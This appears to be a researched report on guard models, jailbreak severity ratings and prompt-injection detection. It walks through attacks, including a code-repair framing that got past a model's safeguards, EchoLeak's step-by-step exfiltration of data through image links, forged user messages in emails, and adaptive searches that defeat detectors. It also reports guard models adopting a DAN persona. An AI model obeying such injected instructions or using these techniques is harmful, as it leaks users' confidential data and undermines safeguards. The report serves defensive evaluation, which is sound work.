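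Two of the guard models, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite Guardian 3.2, sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. When someone asked for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, Granite Guardian wrote one about coffee making people immortal. When a user claimed to be a VIP customer with unlimited returns, Nemotron began to process the return. It also took on the persona in a DAN-style prompt and wrote that it had no restrictions.

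Young regards this as worse than an ordinary miss, because the guard model itself produces harmful content. In most systems, though, a program reads the guard model's output and the user never sees it. The test also limited each answer to 128 tokens, or about 100 words, which leaves little room for detailed instructions. The more common problem would be that the operator gets no verdict.

The miss rate can depend heavily on how an operator's software treats a missing verdict. The study's text says Granite Guardian 3.2 let through only 12.5% of the attacks, but a chart shows 51%. The gap probably consists of attacks for which the program couldn't classify the guard model's answer. Those attacks fail if the software blocks everything the model hasn't labeled safe, but get through if it blocks only what the model has labeled unsafe.

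The instructions around the prompt also affect some models' accuracy. Young tested five of the guard models with seven templates, including the formats that other developers' guard models use. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A poor result for a model like ShieldGemma-2B may partly reflect the tester's choice of template.

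### Newer guards with much lower miss rates

Islam and colleagues report far better results for ARBITER, the guard model that generates arguments for both sides before giving a verdict. When trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak, a dataset for jailbreak research, it missed 3.85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.62% of the harmless prompts. AprielGuard, another recent guard model, caught about as many attacks but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts.

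Islam and colleagues call this an out-of-domain test because they did not train ARBITER on WildJailbreak. But the papers behind the two datasets share six authors, so the datasets may well have similar sources and styles. The result shows how ARBITER handles prompts it had not seen, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle frames invented by an unconnected team.

The published figures imply that about 90% of the WildJailbreak prompts are attacks, so the reported precision of 99.17% is a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 1.2%.

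*SelfGrader*, which has a general model grade each prompt, compares several guards on the same attacks. Its human-written jailbreaks come from the collection by Shen and colleagues. DrAttack disguises the request in a single prompt, and ActorAttack splits it across several messages.

| Guard reading only the user's text | Human-written jailbreaks let through | DrAttack let through | ActorAttack let through |
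|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.20% | 84.00% | 99.83% |
| WildGuard | 3.30% | 50.00% | 96.17% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.80% | 36.00% | 72.67% |
| SelfGrader | 1.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Three of the four guards caught nearly all the human-written jailbreaks, but two of those three missed at least a third of the better disguised attacks. A good score on old persona prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard will catch better disguised requests.

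SelfGrader also did better than Llama Guard against three kinds of attack that revise their prompts in response to feedback. The attacks' average success rate was 40.33 percentage points lower with SelfGrader. In a separate test, an algorithm searched for a string of text that would make a guard label a prompt "allowed". None of the prompts got past SelfGrader, while 29.2% got past SelfDefend. An attacker who knew SelfGrader's scoring formula could aim the search at the final score, and resisting one search method does not show that SelfGrader would resist this too.

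SelfGrader has no safety training of its own, so its developers could not have trained it to fit the test prompts. But its instructions include graded examples, and without them it let through 70.27% of the attacks instead of 2.51%. The developers based these examples on categories of harm from OpenAI's guidance and earlier jailbreak studies, including JailbreakBench, which also supplied some of the test prompts. The subjects of the test prompts were therefore not entirely new to the system, though the attack methods may have been.

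When the team regenerated the examples five times, the share of attacks let through changed by no more than half a percentage point. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky set, although every set came from the same procedure. A finer grading scale also helped, as SelfGrader let through 11.07% of the attacks with two possible grades and 2.51% with 101.

Young tested neither ARBITER nor SelfGrader, so these results don't show how they would score on his corporate and research prompts. His new set is the clearest out-of-sample test cited here, but it is also the smallest and has the most debatable labels.

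### Claude Fable 5 and the request to repair code

A benchmark counts every miss equally, whether the user wanted safety advice or malware. In June 2026, a dispute over a single framed request showed how much the severity of a miss can matter.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

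Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the order, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Techzine says the researchers rephrased a red-teaming exercise (a simulated attack to test defences) as a repair job, and that the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code".

A request to repair something is an effective frame because it can require the step that a safeguard restricts. Unless someone has already pointed out the flaw, a model has to find it before fixing it. In a later post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic listed four categories of request that its classifiers should distinguish.

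| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
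| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

A request to fix a codebase could belong to any of the last three categories, depending on which flaws the code contains. A classifier that reads only the request would have to find those flaws itself to tell which category applies. Fable 5's classifiers also check the model's output, which gives them more evidence, but a repaired program may contain much the same information as a list of its flaws.

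Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, in effect choosing a low threshold. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, a user who gets past the classifier does not necessarily get anything dangerous.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak on this basis. Suppose the shop's filter blocks every message about staff discounts as a precaution, including harmless questions about who is entitled to one. A minor jailbreak would get the chatbot to answer one of these harmless questions. A narrow harmful jailbreak would get it to reveal the discount code. A universal jailbreak would get it to reveal anything the shop wanted to keep secret.

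### The dispute over its seriousness

Anthropic considers the Amazon jailbreak minor. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a small number of simple, known flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases by leading developers.

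By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and had tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern in general terms: if users can jailbreak a leading model into producing tools for cyberattacks, those tools could reach people who threaten national security. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* cites the case to show why limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, although it calls this one "alleged" and narrow. Techzine agrees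 with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The jailbreak would be much more serious if the same wording also worked on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the Mythos models, but most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting the restrictions lifted.

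The government lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The government may have decided that the danger had been small or that Anthropic had dealt with it, so its decision doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is for a known attack, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will handle new ones. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. When this happens, Fable 5 users get a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a programmer whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer,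 but a somewhat worse one.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, but that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible. Universal jailbreaks exist for other leading models. An AI Frontiers article cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of them in two of four such models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

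### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for comparing their views. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework is meant to supply one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

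The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure its severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to use it.

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model is about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards |
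| Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target, and the attacker can't adapt it | The technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated areas of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to carry out an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

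Adding the results for severity and likelihood gives an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can lower or raise the rating. A jailbreak that provides nothing new gets a low rating even if anyone can find and use it. A score of 0 means that a company should handle the problem through its usual policies and security procedures, though the Forum stresses that the jailbreak can still be harmful.

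The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published soon after Fable 5's return. Anthropic's version has five levels, from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Otherwise, the four scores set a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software.

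A filter's miss rate affects a jailbreak's rating because it changes how much effort the attack takes. In its first outline of the criteria, Anthropic proposed a high ease-of-use score for a technique that works on the first or second try, and a low score for one that takes skilled prompting and many retries. A jailbreak would therefore tend to get a lower rating against a filter that misses 5% of attempts than against one that misses 90%, even if a successful attack produced the same result.

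Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain. It would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

This approach helps a developer decide what to fix first, since blocking one route achieves little if attackers have equally good alternatives. But it also means that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall because another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though an attacker could do as much harm with the jailbroken model as before.

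In the Fable 5 case, the framework would narrow the dispute mainly to capability gain. The jailbreak was a plain request to fix code, which takes little skill and which anyone can now read about in the press, so it would probably have scored high for ease of discovery and fairly high for ease of deployment. On Anthropic's account, its capability gain was 0. If the same request could also have uncovered flaws that other models could not find, the score might have been as high as 3. Assessors would need to try the technique on harder code and run other models on the same material to decide between the two scores.

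Techzine warns that standards drafted by a leading company such as Anthropic could favour that company, and that Chinese developers of open models are unlikely to follow them. It also noted that Anthropic did not name OpenAI among the partners for its own draft. OpenAI does belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum's version has a broader base.

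## Injected instructions that read like ordinary work

A classifier could not tell from the request to fix a codebase whether the result would be dangerous, because that depended on the code. Prompt injections that ask for something routine are similarly hard to classify. Whether such an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted done, and a classifier may not be able to determine either reliably from the text.

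### Who wrote it, and what the user asked for

Suppose the shop's manager has an agent that reads emails, changes the delivery calendar and writes to a tracking file, which suppliers can also open. While working on a delivery, the agent comes across the line "Log this change in the tracking file".

| Who wrote the line | What the manager asked the agent to do | Should the agent obey the line? |
|---|---|---|
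| The manager, in the shop's delivery procedure | Move Tuesday's delivery, following the procedure | Yes |
| A stranger, in an email about the delivery | Move Tuesday's delivery | No |
| A supplier, in an email about the delivery | Summarise today's emails | No |
| A supplier, in an email about the delivery | Do what the supplier's email asks | Yes |

If the agent obeys the stranger, anyone who can open the file learns when the shop will have new stock. The supplier in the third row may have meant no harm and been writing to the shop's staff, but the manager asked only for a summary. A detector that reads only the line must classify it the same way every time, so it will be wrong in two of the four cases. Reading the whole email helps only if the detector can rely on what the email says about its author.

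*AlignSentinel* (2026) argues that existing detectors typically treat any instruction in a document as malicious, which causes false alarms when the instruction is part of the task. It proposes three classes instead of two: instructions that conflict with the intended task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instructions. The criticism doesn't apply to Prompt Guard 2, which flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions and is therefore more likely to miss an injected instruction that reads like ordinary work.

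Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe the problem with a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, using five parameters:

- the sender (here, whoever wrote the line)
- the receiver (everyone who can open the tracking file)
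- the subject (the shop, whose deliveries the file describes)
- the type of information (delivery times)
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition that permits the flow (the manager's authorisation)

On this view, many injections work by giving a false value for one parameter, where the action would be proper if that value were true. An email might claim to come from the manager, or say that the manager has already approved the change.

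### How detectors score instructions without hostile wording

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to test whether detectors notice false claims of authority. The emails in each pair differ by one clause. In one email, the clause claims authority for the request, for example by saying that company policy lets the recipient's assistant reply. In the other, it makes a neutral request, such as asking for confirmation of a meeting. Neither email contains the usual override wording.

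Meta's first Prompt Guard separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2 did so with 0.59, both close to chance. Meta did not design either model to check claims of authority, so these scores reflect a gap in coverage more than a malfunction.

The correct response also depended on the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant two emails, each under a request that authorised only reading and under one that authorised replies. The assistant should reply to both emails when replies are authorised and to neither otherwise, so no score based on the email alone could be right in both cases.

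The protected models often got this wrong too. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. Meta SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim added only three or four percentage points, so most of the errors came from acting on any request in an email, whether or not it claimed authority.

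*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested an innocently worded instruction hidden in an ordinary document. Protect AI's detector scored it 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored it 0.005, and the smaller one scored it 0.003. No workable threshold would flag an instruction with scores that low.

The surrounding text also mattered, at least for Protect AI's detector. It scored an instruction 0.600 when the surrounding text was 600 characters of neutral padding, but 0.007 when it was an ordinary document of the same length, so dilution by length can't explain the difference. The coherent document seems to have made the instruction look harmless, and agents normally read coherent documents. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instruction near zero whatever surrounded it.

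### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or access, for example by posing as a colleague. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include orders for visiting AI agents, and models often obeyed. As models became less vulnerable to such orders, attackers began to add plausible reasons and false claims of authority.

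The post's main example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, with a list of ordinary tasks, and said that the recipient's assistant had permission to send an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

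In what OpenAI calls "AI firewalling", a classifier sits between the agent and the outside world and sorts incoming text into attacks and normal input. OpenAI says these systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A case from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows what that context might be. An email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email only if the approval is real, but a false claim can use identical wording. Someone with access to the approval records could easily check, but a classifier that sees only the email can't. Distrusting every such claim would also block refunds that the head of department had approved.

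OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes be deceived. Employers limit how much such a worker can give away, and OpenAI recommends similar limits for agents.

The post gives no miss rates for any classifier, and its claim about what real attackers do is based on OpenAI's own experience. It also says that most attacks of this kind that OpenAI knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses.

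### EchoLeak

The best-documented failure of an injection detector in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the vulnerability in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) draws on Aim Labs' disclosure to describe the attack.

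1. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as a normal business request to the employee. Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Following the email, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter that should have removed outside links did not recognise the format.
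4. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, through a Microsoft service that its security rules allowed, and so sent the details to the attacker.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack could expose anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, such as internal files and messages. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave the employee no sign of where the problem came from.

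According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a blunt order to ignore previous instructions and send data to an address. It missed an email with the same aim that was worded like a request one person might make to another. An office inbox is full of such requests, so a classifier strict enough to stop this email would probably have stopped many genuine ones.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and links in the exploited format from outside content. The patches also reportedly let companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Both changes work whether or not the classifier recognises an email as an attack.

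Aim Labs and Microsoft published the details in June 2025, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The only known use was the researchers' own demonstration, so EchoLeak is better described as proof that a prompt injection could steal data from a production system. Reddy and Gujral instead call it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to do so.

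### Why style can give a text authority

If a detector misses an instruction in an email, the protected model might still ignore it because of where it came from. Special markers in a chat model's input show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool such as a search engine. Developers train models to obey the user and treat tool output only as information.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that the markers labeling the source of each text influence a model much less than developers intend. According to the paper, a model identifies the source largely by how the text sounds, so it can treat an instruction on a web page as the user's if it sounds like something a user would write.

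To test this, they built probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in every version, so a probe could learn only what the markers changed inside the model. For each token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe estimates

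Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

which is the probability that the model represents the token as the user's text.

Ye and colleagues then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four open models, though it should have fallen to about zero if the markers determined the score. The corresponding score for tool output never exceeded 20%.

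The measure also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it with 212 templates, some of which stated that the words came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

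This correlation could arise because some templates were more persuasive for other reasons. A separate experiment by Ye and colleagues provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. They added forged reasoning, written to resemble the target model's own, to harmful requests. When another model rewrote the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing that style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

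The paper concludes that the boundaries between roles do not exist in a model's internal representation, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In one of its tests, most models resisted ordinary injections in at least 98% of attempts. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns, but the experiments don't rule out that the markers contribute. The team also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and did not test input filters.

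Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a related weakness in larger commercial models. They had a language model write emails intended to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply the user had not authorised, and revise each email up to 15 times. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to include a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as a real instruction. Without further changes, the best emails also succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

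An application usually knows where a text came from, even if the model gets it wrong. Ye and colleagues suggest detecting injections by flagging text whose apparent role inside the model differs from its real source. They leave the idea for others to test.

### Static and adaptive tests

The jump from 0.67% to 96.7% came from letting the attacker revise its attacks. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks against a defence and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes each attack in response to what the defence does. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, includes both tests. Its adaptive test first tries the injection already on the page. If that fails, a generator rewrites the injection using the agent's response.

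Static tests are easy to run and repeat. They show how a defence handles attacks already in circulation, but provide little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who has a reason to get past it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough adaptive test of published defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three used additional prompts, three retrained the protected model, four were detectors, and two relied on a test hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

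The team attacked the four detectors on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. An automated search generated injections, scored the results and refined the best ones, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The figures below are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median includes only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
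|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard would look perfect if tested only on the fixed attack. It was still the most resistant of the four detectors to the adaptive search, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. Prompt Guard hardly reduced the agent's usefulness, but it stopped very little, even of the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if an operator reduced their false alarms to an acceptable level.

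The protected model also affected the results. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no detector, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding PIGuard lowered this to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, but Prompt Guard made no difference. The rate with Protect AI's detector was 81%, but this figure isn't directly comparable because the team left out some scenarios for that detector.

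Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary office procedure. Some presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could help the user, and others cited a company policy or posed as a note from an event's organiser. One that got past Protect AI's detector described deleting a file as the required way to log a calendar change. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can't flag such text out of context without raising many more false alarms.

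DataSentinel, which tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret string, also failed. Nasr and colleagues used a separate attack against it, in which a language model learned from its successes. The attack redefined the terms of the task instead of openly replacing it. It got past the detector every time and switched the protected model from judging the mood of a text to identifying spam, or the reverse. The protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

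### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try.

Most individual attempts failed. Against Prompt Guard 2, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the protected model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had. These rates are a poor measure of how well a detector protects a model.

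Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence's developers should try as hard as they can to break it, and that withstanding an automated attack is necessary but not sufficient. An evaluation that finds no successful attack doesn't show that none exists. They recommend that developers let people attack the defence and tell those people how it works. They also warn that the classifiers used to judge whether an attack succeeded can make mistakes, and say they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

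### How realistic the attackers were

Operators could reasonably object that few criminals have the advantages Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers. The attackers had large computing budgets because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. The automated search also received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails instructions to a stranger's AI assistant normally sees neither the verdict nor the score, and may never find out what the assistant did.

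The objection is weaker for Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, which anyone can download and test privately. Model Armor is proprietary, so testing it privately is harder. The median number of queries was also modest, at 21 to 46 for the four detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human participants succeeded without detector scores, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, which a real outsider could not.

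In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with less information, which could see the protected model's output but no detector scores. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model to write injections, rewarding it each time the protected model carried one out. After training on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, it attacked defences on 13 benchmarks. Against an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the better of two fixed attacks. None of the other defences they tested, including Prompt Guard, PIGuard and DataSentinel, both resisted the attacker and left the protected model useful, and those that preserved usefulness best were easier to break.

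The protected models in those tests were also small (four or eight billion parameters) and may have been unusually easy to redirect. The same method did less well against GPT-5 Nano on AgentDojo, where a single attempt succeeded 24% of the time. Training on more varied tasks raised this to 52%, while none of the fixed attacks in the comparison exceeded 2%. The attacker still needed repeated access to a working copy of the target during training.

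Nasr and colleagues still see a limited role for detectors in a broader defence, describing them as easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This is consistent with EchoLeak, where the classifier would reportedly have stopped the crude version of the email.

### PromptArmor and other later defences

PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose model to find and delete injected text, has some of the best published results on static attacks. Shi and colleagues found that PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 54.53% to zero. The agent also completed 72.02% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 64.27%, because it could keep working with the cleaned documents.

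Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive test with AgentVigil, a tool that generates attack templates and keeps the ones that work. They ran it against agents protected by PromptArmor and selected the five best templates. These achieved only 0.34% of the attacker's goals, and PromptArmor missed 2.26% of the contaminated texts.

This was a weak test, however. The same five templates succeeded only 36.99% of the time against agents with no defence, less often than the four standard templates. Templates developed against undefended agents reached 70.48%. The search apparently failed to find strong attacks while PromptArmor was running, which could mean that PromptArmor is robust or that the search was poor.

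None of the defences Yin and colleagues tested, including PromptArmor, both withstood their trained attacker and kept the protected model useful. PromptArmor's accuracy also depends on the model that runs it. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters missed 75.71% of contaminated texts when it reasoned first and wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean ones when it didn't. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind.

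Other researchers' static tests were also less favourable than the original one. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, attacks on a small Llama model protected by PromptArmor succeeded between 1.7% and 58.5% of the time, depending on their style. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the success rate never exceeded 4.0%. The paper suggests that PromptArmor depends on whether its underlying model can already recognise a given style of attack.

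*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how much the choice of test cases matters. Against a recent protected model, attacks from a selection of older cases never succeeded, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 7.5% with either PromptArmor or a DeBERTa detector. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the detector. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the drop from 17.5% to 7.5% may amount to four attacks.

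Some developers still report success against adaptive attacks of their own design. *PIShield* (2025), which detects injections from a language model's internal features, reports consistently low miss rates on four benchmarks. It suggests that evading the detector and redirecting the protected model may be contradictory goals. Nasr and colleagues achieved both against every detector they tried, but they did not test PIShield. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), by contrast, one of the project's own detectors went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to catching none when the attacker adapted, though the test was far too small to give a reliable rate.

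The protected models have improved since Nasr and colleagues' tests, although determined attackers still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most resistant model and the strongest attacker. As a target, it withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% when the attacker could use the full budget.

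## What has been proved about filtering prompts

Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they attacked, but tests cannot show whether a better filter would also fail, so several researchers have looked for mathematical limits. The most substantial result comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that someone could build a language model, and a matching way to disguise harmful requests, so that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the disguised requests from harmless ones.

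### The main theorem

The theorem involves four programs:

- The harmless generator, G, is a language model that writes prompts an honest user might send. Its prompts must vary a great deal, and the filter must let them through.
- The adversarial generator, G′, takes a harmful request m and writes a prompt with m hidden in it. It runs about as fast as G.
- The protected model, M′, is a modified version of an ordinary model M that takes about t steps per token.
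- The filter reads the prompt and has far less time. Its running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

For every G and M, there exist a G′ and an M′ with three properties:

1. When a prompt from G′ hides the request m, M′ answers almost exactly as M would answer m itself.
2. When a prompt comes from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.
3. No filter within the time limit can tell the two kinds of prompt apart much better than by guessing.

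A filter that blocked the adversarial prompts would therefore block harmless ones nearly as often.

### Time-lock puzzles

The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Making the puzzle is quick. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The sender picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number r. The solution is

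s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To find it, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder, and repeats this t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The sender has a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then s = r^e mod n

Suppose p is 5, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 1,000,000. A solver who knows only that n is 55 faces a million squarings. The sender works out that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 40, so the solution is 2^16 mod 55. That takes four squarings, which give 4, 16, 36 and 31. Anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use enormous primes. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but cryptographers have not found one in decades of trying.

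### How the proof hides a request

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, then uses random bits to pick one. G′ replaces those bits with a time-lock puzzle, followed by the harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Since these bits look random, the resulting prompt looks like any other prompt from G. At the shop, the prompt might be a question about kettles whose exact wording encodes a request for the staff discount code.

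M′ reverses the process:

1. It works out from the wording which bits produced the prompt. This is possible because G is public.
2. It solves the puzzle by squaring t times.
3. It uses the solution to decrypt the rest of the bits.
4. If the result is a harmful request, it answers that. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt.

The filter can also recover the bits, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look random.

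A single token doesn't always reveal which bits the generator used. If a token has a probability of 3/4, for example, three of the four possible pairs of bits lead to it. Ball and colleagues designed a sampling method that carries the leftover randomness into the choice of the next token, so that later tokens reveal the missing information. They also had to disguise n, because a product of two primes is not a random number. G′ includes only a scrambled, slightly shortened form of n, and M′ tries every number that could have produced it.

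Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the puzzle is delivered in the protected model's random seed, alongside an innocent prompt. In the paper's construction, the puzzle is in the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to control the seed.

### Secret keys, public keys and output filters

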